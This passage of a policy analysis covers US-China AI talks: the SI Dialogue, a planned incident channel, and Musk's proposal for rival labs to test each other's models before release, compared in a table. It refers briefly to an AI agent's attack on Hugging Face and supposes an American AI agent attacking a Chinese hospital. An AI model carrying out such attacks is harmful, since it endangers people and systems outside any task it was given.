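American and Chinese officials have discussed AI at least once, at the September trade talks. It is unclear whether the SI Dialogue has met since then. By 5 December neither government appeared to have announced a separate session, although China had promised one in November. Officials may have talked privately in Shenzhen, as Bessent had planned. Or the governments may regard the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, which is how Yonhap had read the fact sheet. If so, it was part of an hour that also had to cover trade, Taiwan and Iran.

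There is also no public sign that the incident channel is running. In mid-November, more than six weeks after the two governments agreed to establish it, Bessent still spoke of building it as a hope. Such a line can take a long time to set up, so the delay doesn't mean either side has abandoned it. But if an American AI agent had attacked a Chinese hospital that autumn, the two governments would probably have had to use their ordinary diplomatic contacts.

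In Shenzhen, the two sides agreed to draw up an "action plan" for stable relations. It could also include AI talks, but Xinhua doesn't list its contents.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariffs will probably take up much of that meeting. Reuters expects the leaders to deal with planned tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each side and with the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that the two sides might start with something easy to build trust.

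The G20 is unlikely to produce AI rules because its host, the United States, has asked the group not to govern AI. Trump and Xi could still use their own meeting to announce a date for the SI Dialogue or contacts for the channel, since neither announcement would require the other members' agreement.

### Musk's proposal beside the government measures

None of the measures the two governments have announced includes cross-lab testing. The table compares Musk's September proposal with the four official measures, two of which are known only from Bessent's statements.

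| | Participants | Timing | Access to models | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's proposal | Five American labs and three or four Chinese ones | Before each release, starting immediately | Rivals test unreleased models through an API | The developer fixes the fault or risks a public warning and lawsuits |
| SI Dialogue | The two governments | Next exchange due in November 2026 | None | None announced |
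| Incident channel | The two governments | After something goes wrong | None | One government informs the other |
| Exchange of testing standards | The two governments, as Bessent hoped | No date | None | Each country acts on its own results |
| Human involvement in military decisions | The two governments, by Bessent's account | No date | None | None announced |

The timing of Musk's proposed tests is less of an advantage than it seems, because tests before release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. An incident channel could have covered the attack if the two governments had defined incidents broadly enough.

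The two approaches also conflict over publicity. Under Musk's plan, a developer fixes a fault because its rivals may publicize it. The government channel needs confidentiality, because a government is more likely to admit an accident if the other side keeps quiet. A Chinese lab that found a dangerous flaw in a GPT model would therefore have to choose between warning the public, as Musk wanted, and leaving the matter to officials.

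The closest official counterpart to the early access Musk proposed is the voluntary US government review under Trump's June executive order. Chinese testers take no part in it, and Chinese labs don't submit their models.

Musk tried to do without the two governments, whose September agreement did not include the labs. An American lab that wanted to test a Chinese model before its release would probably need approval from both governments, and the SI Dialogue would be an obvious place to arrange it.
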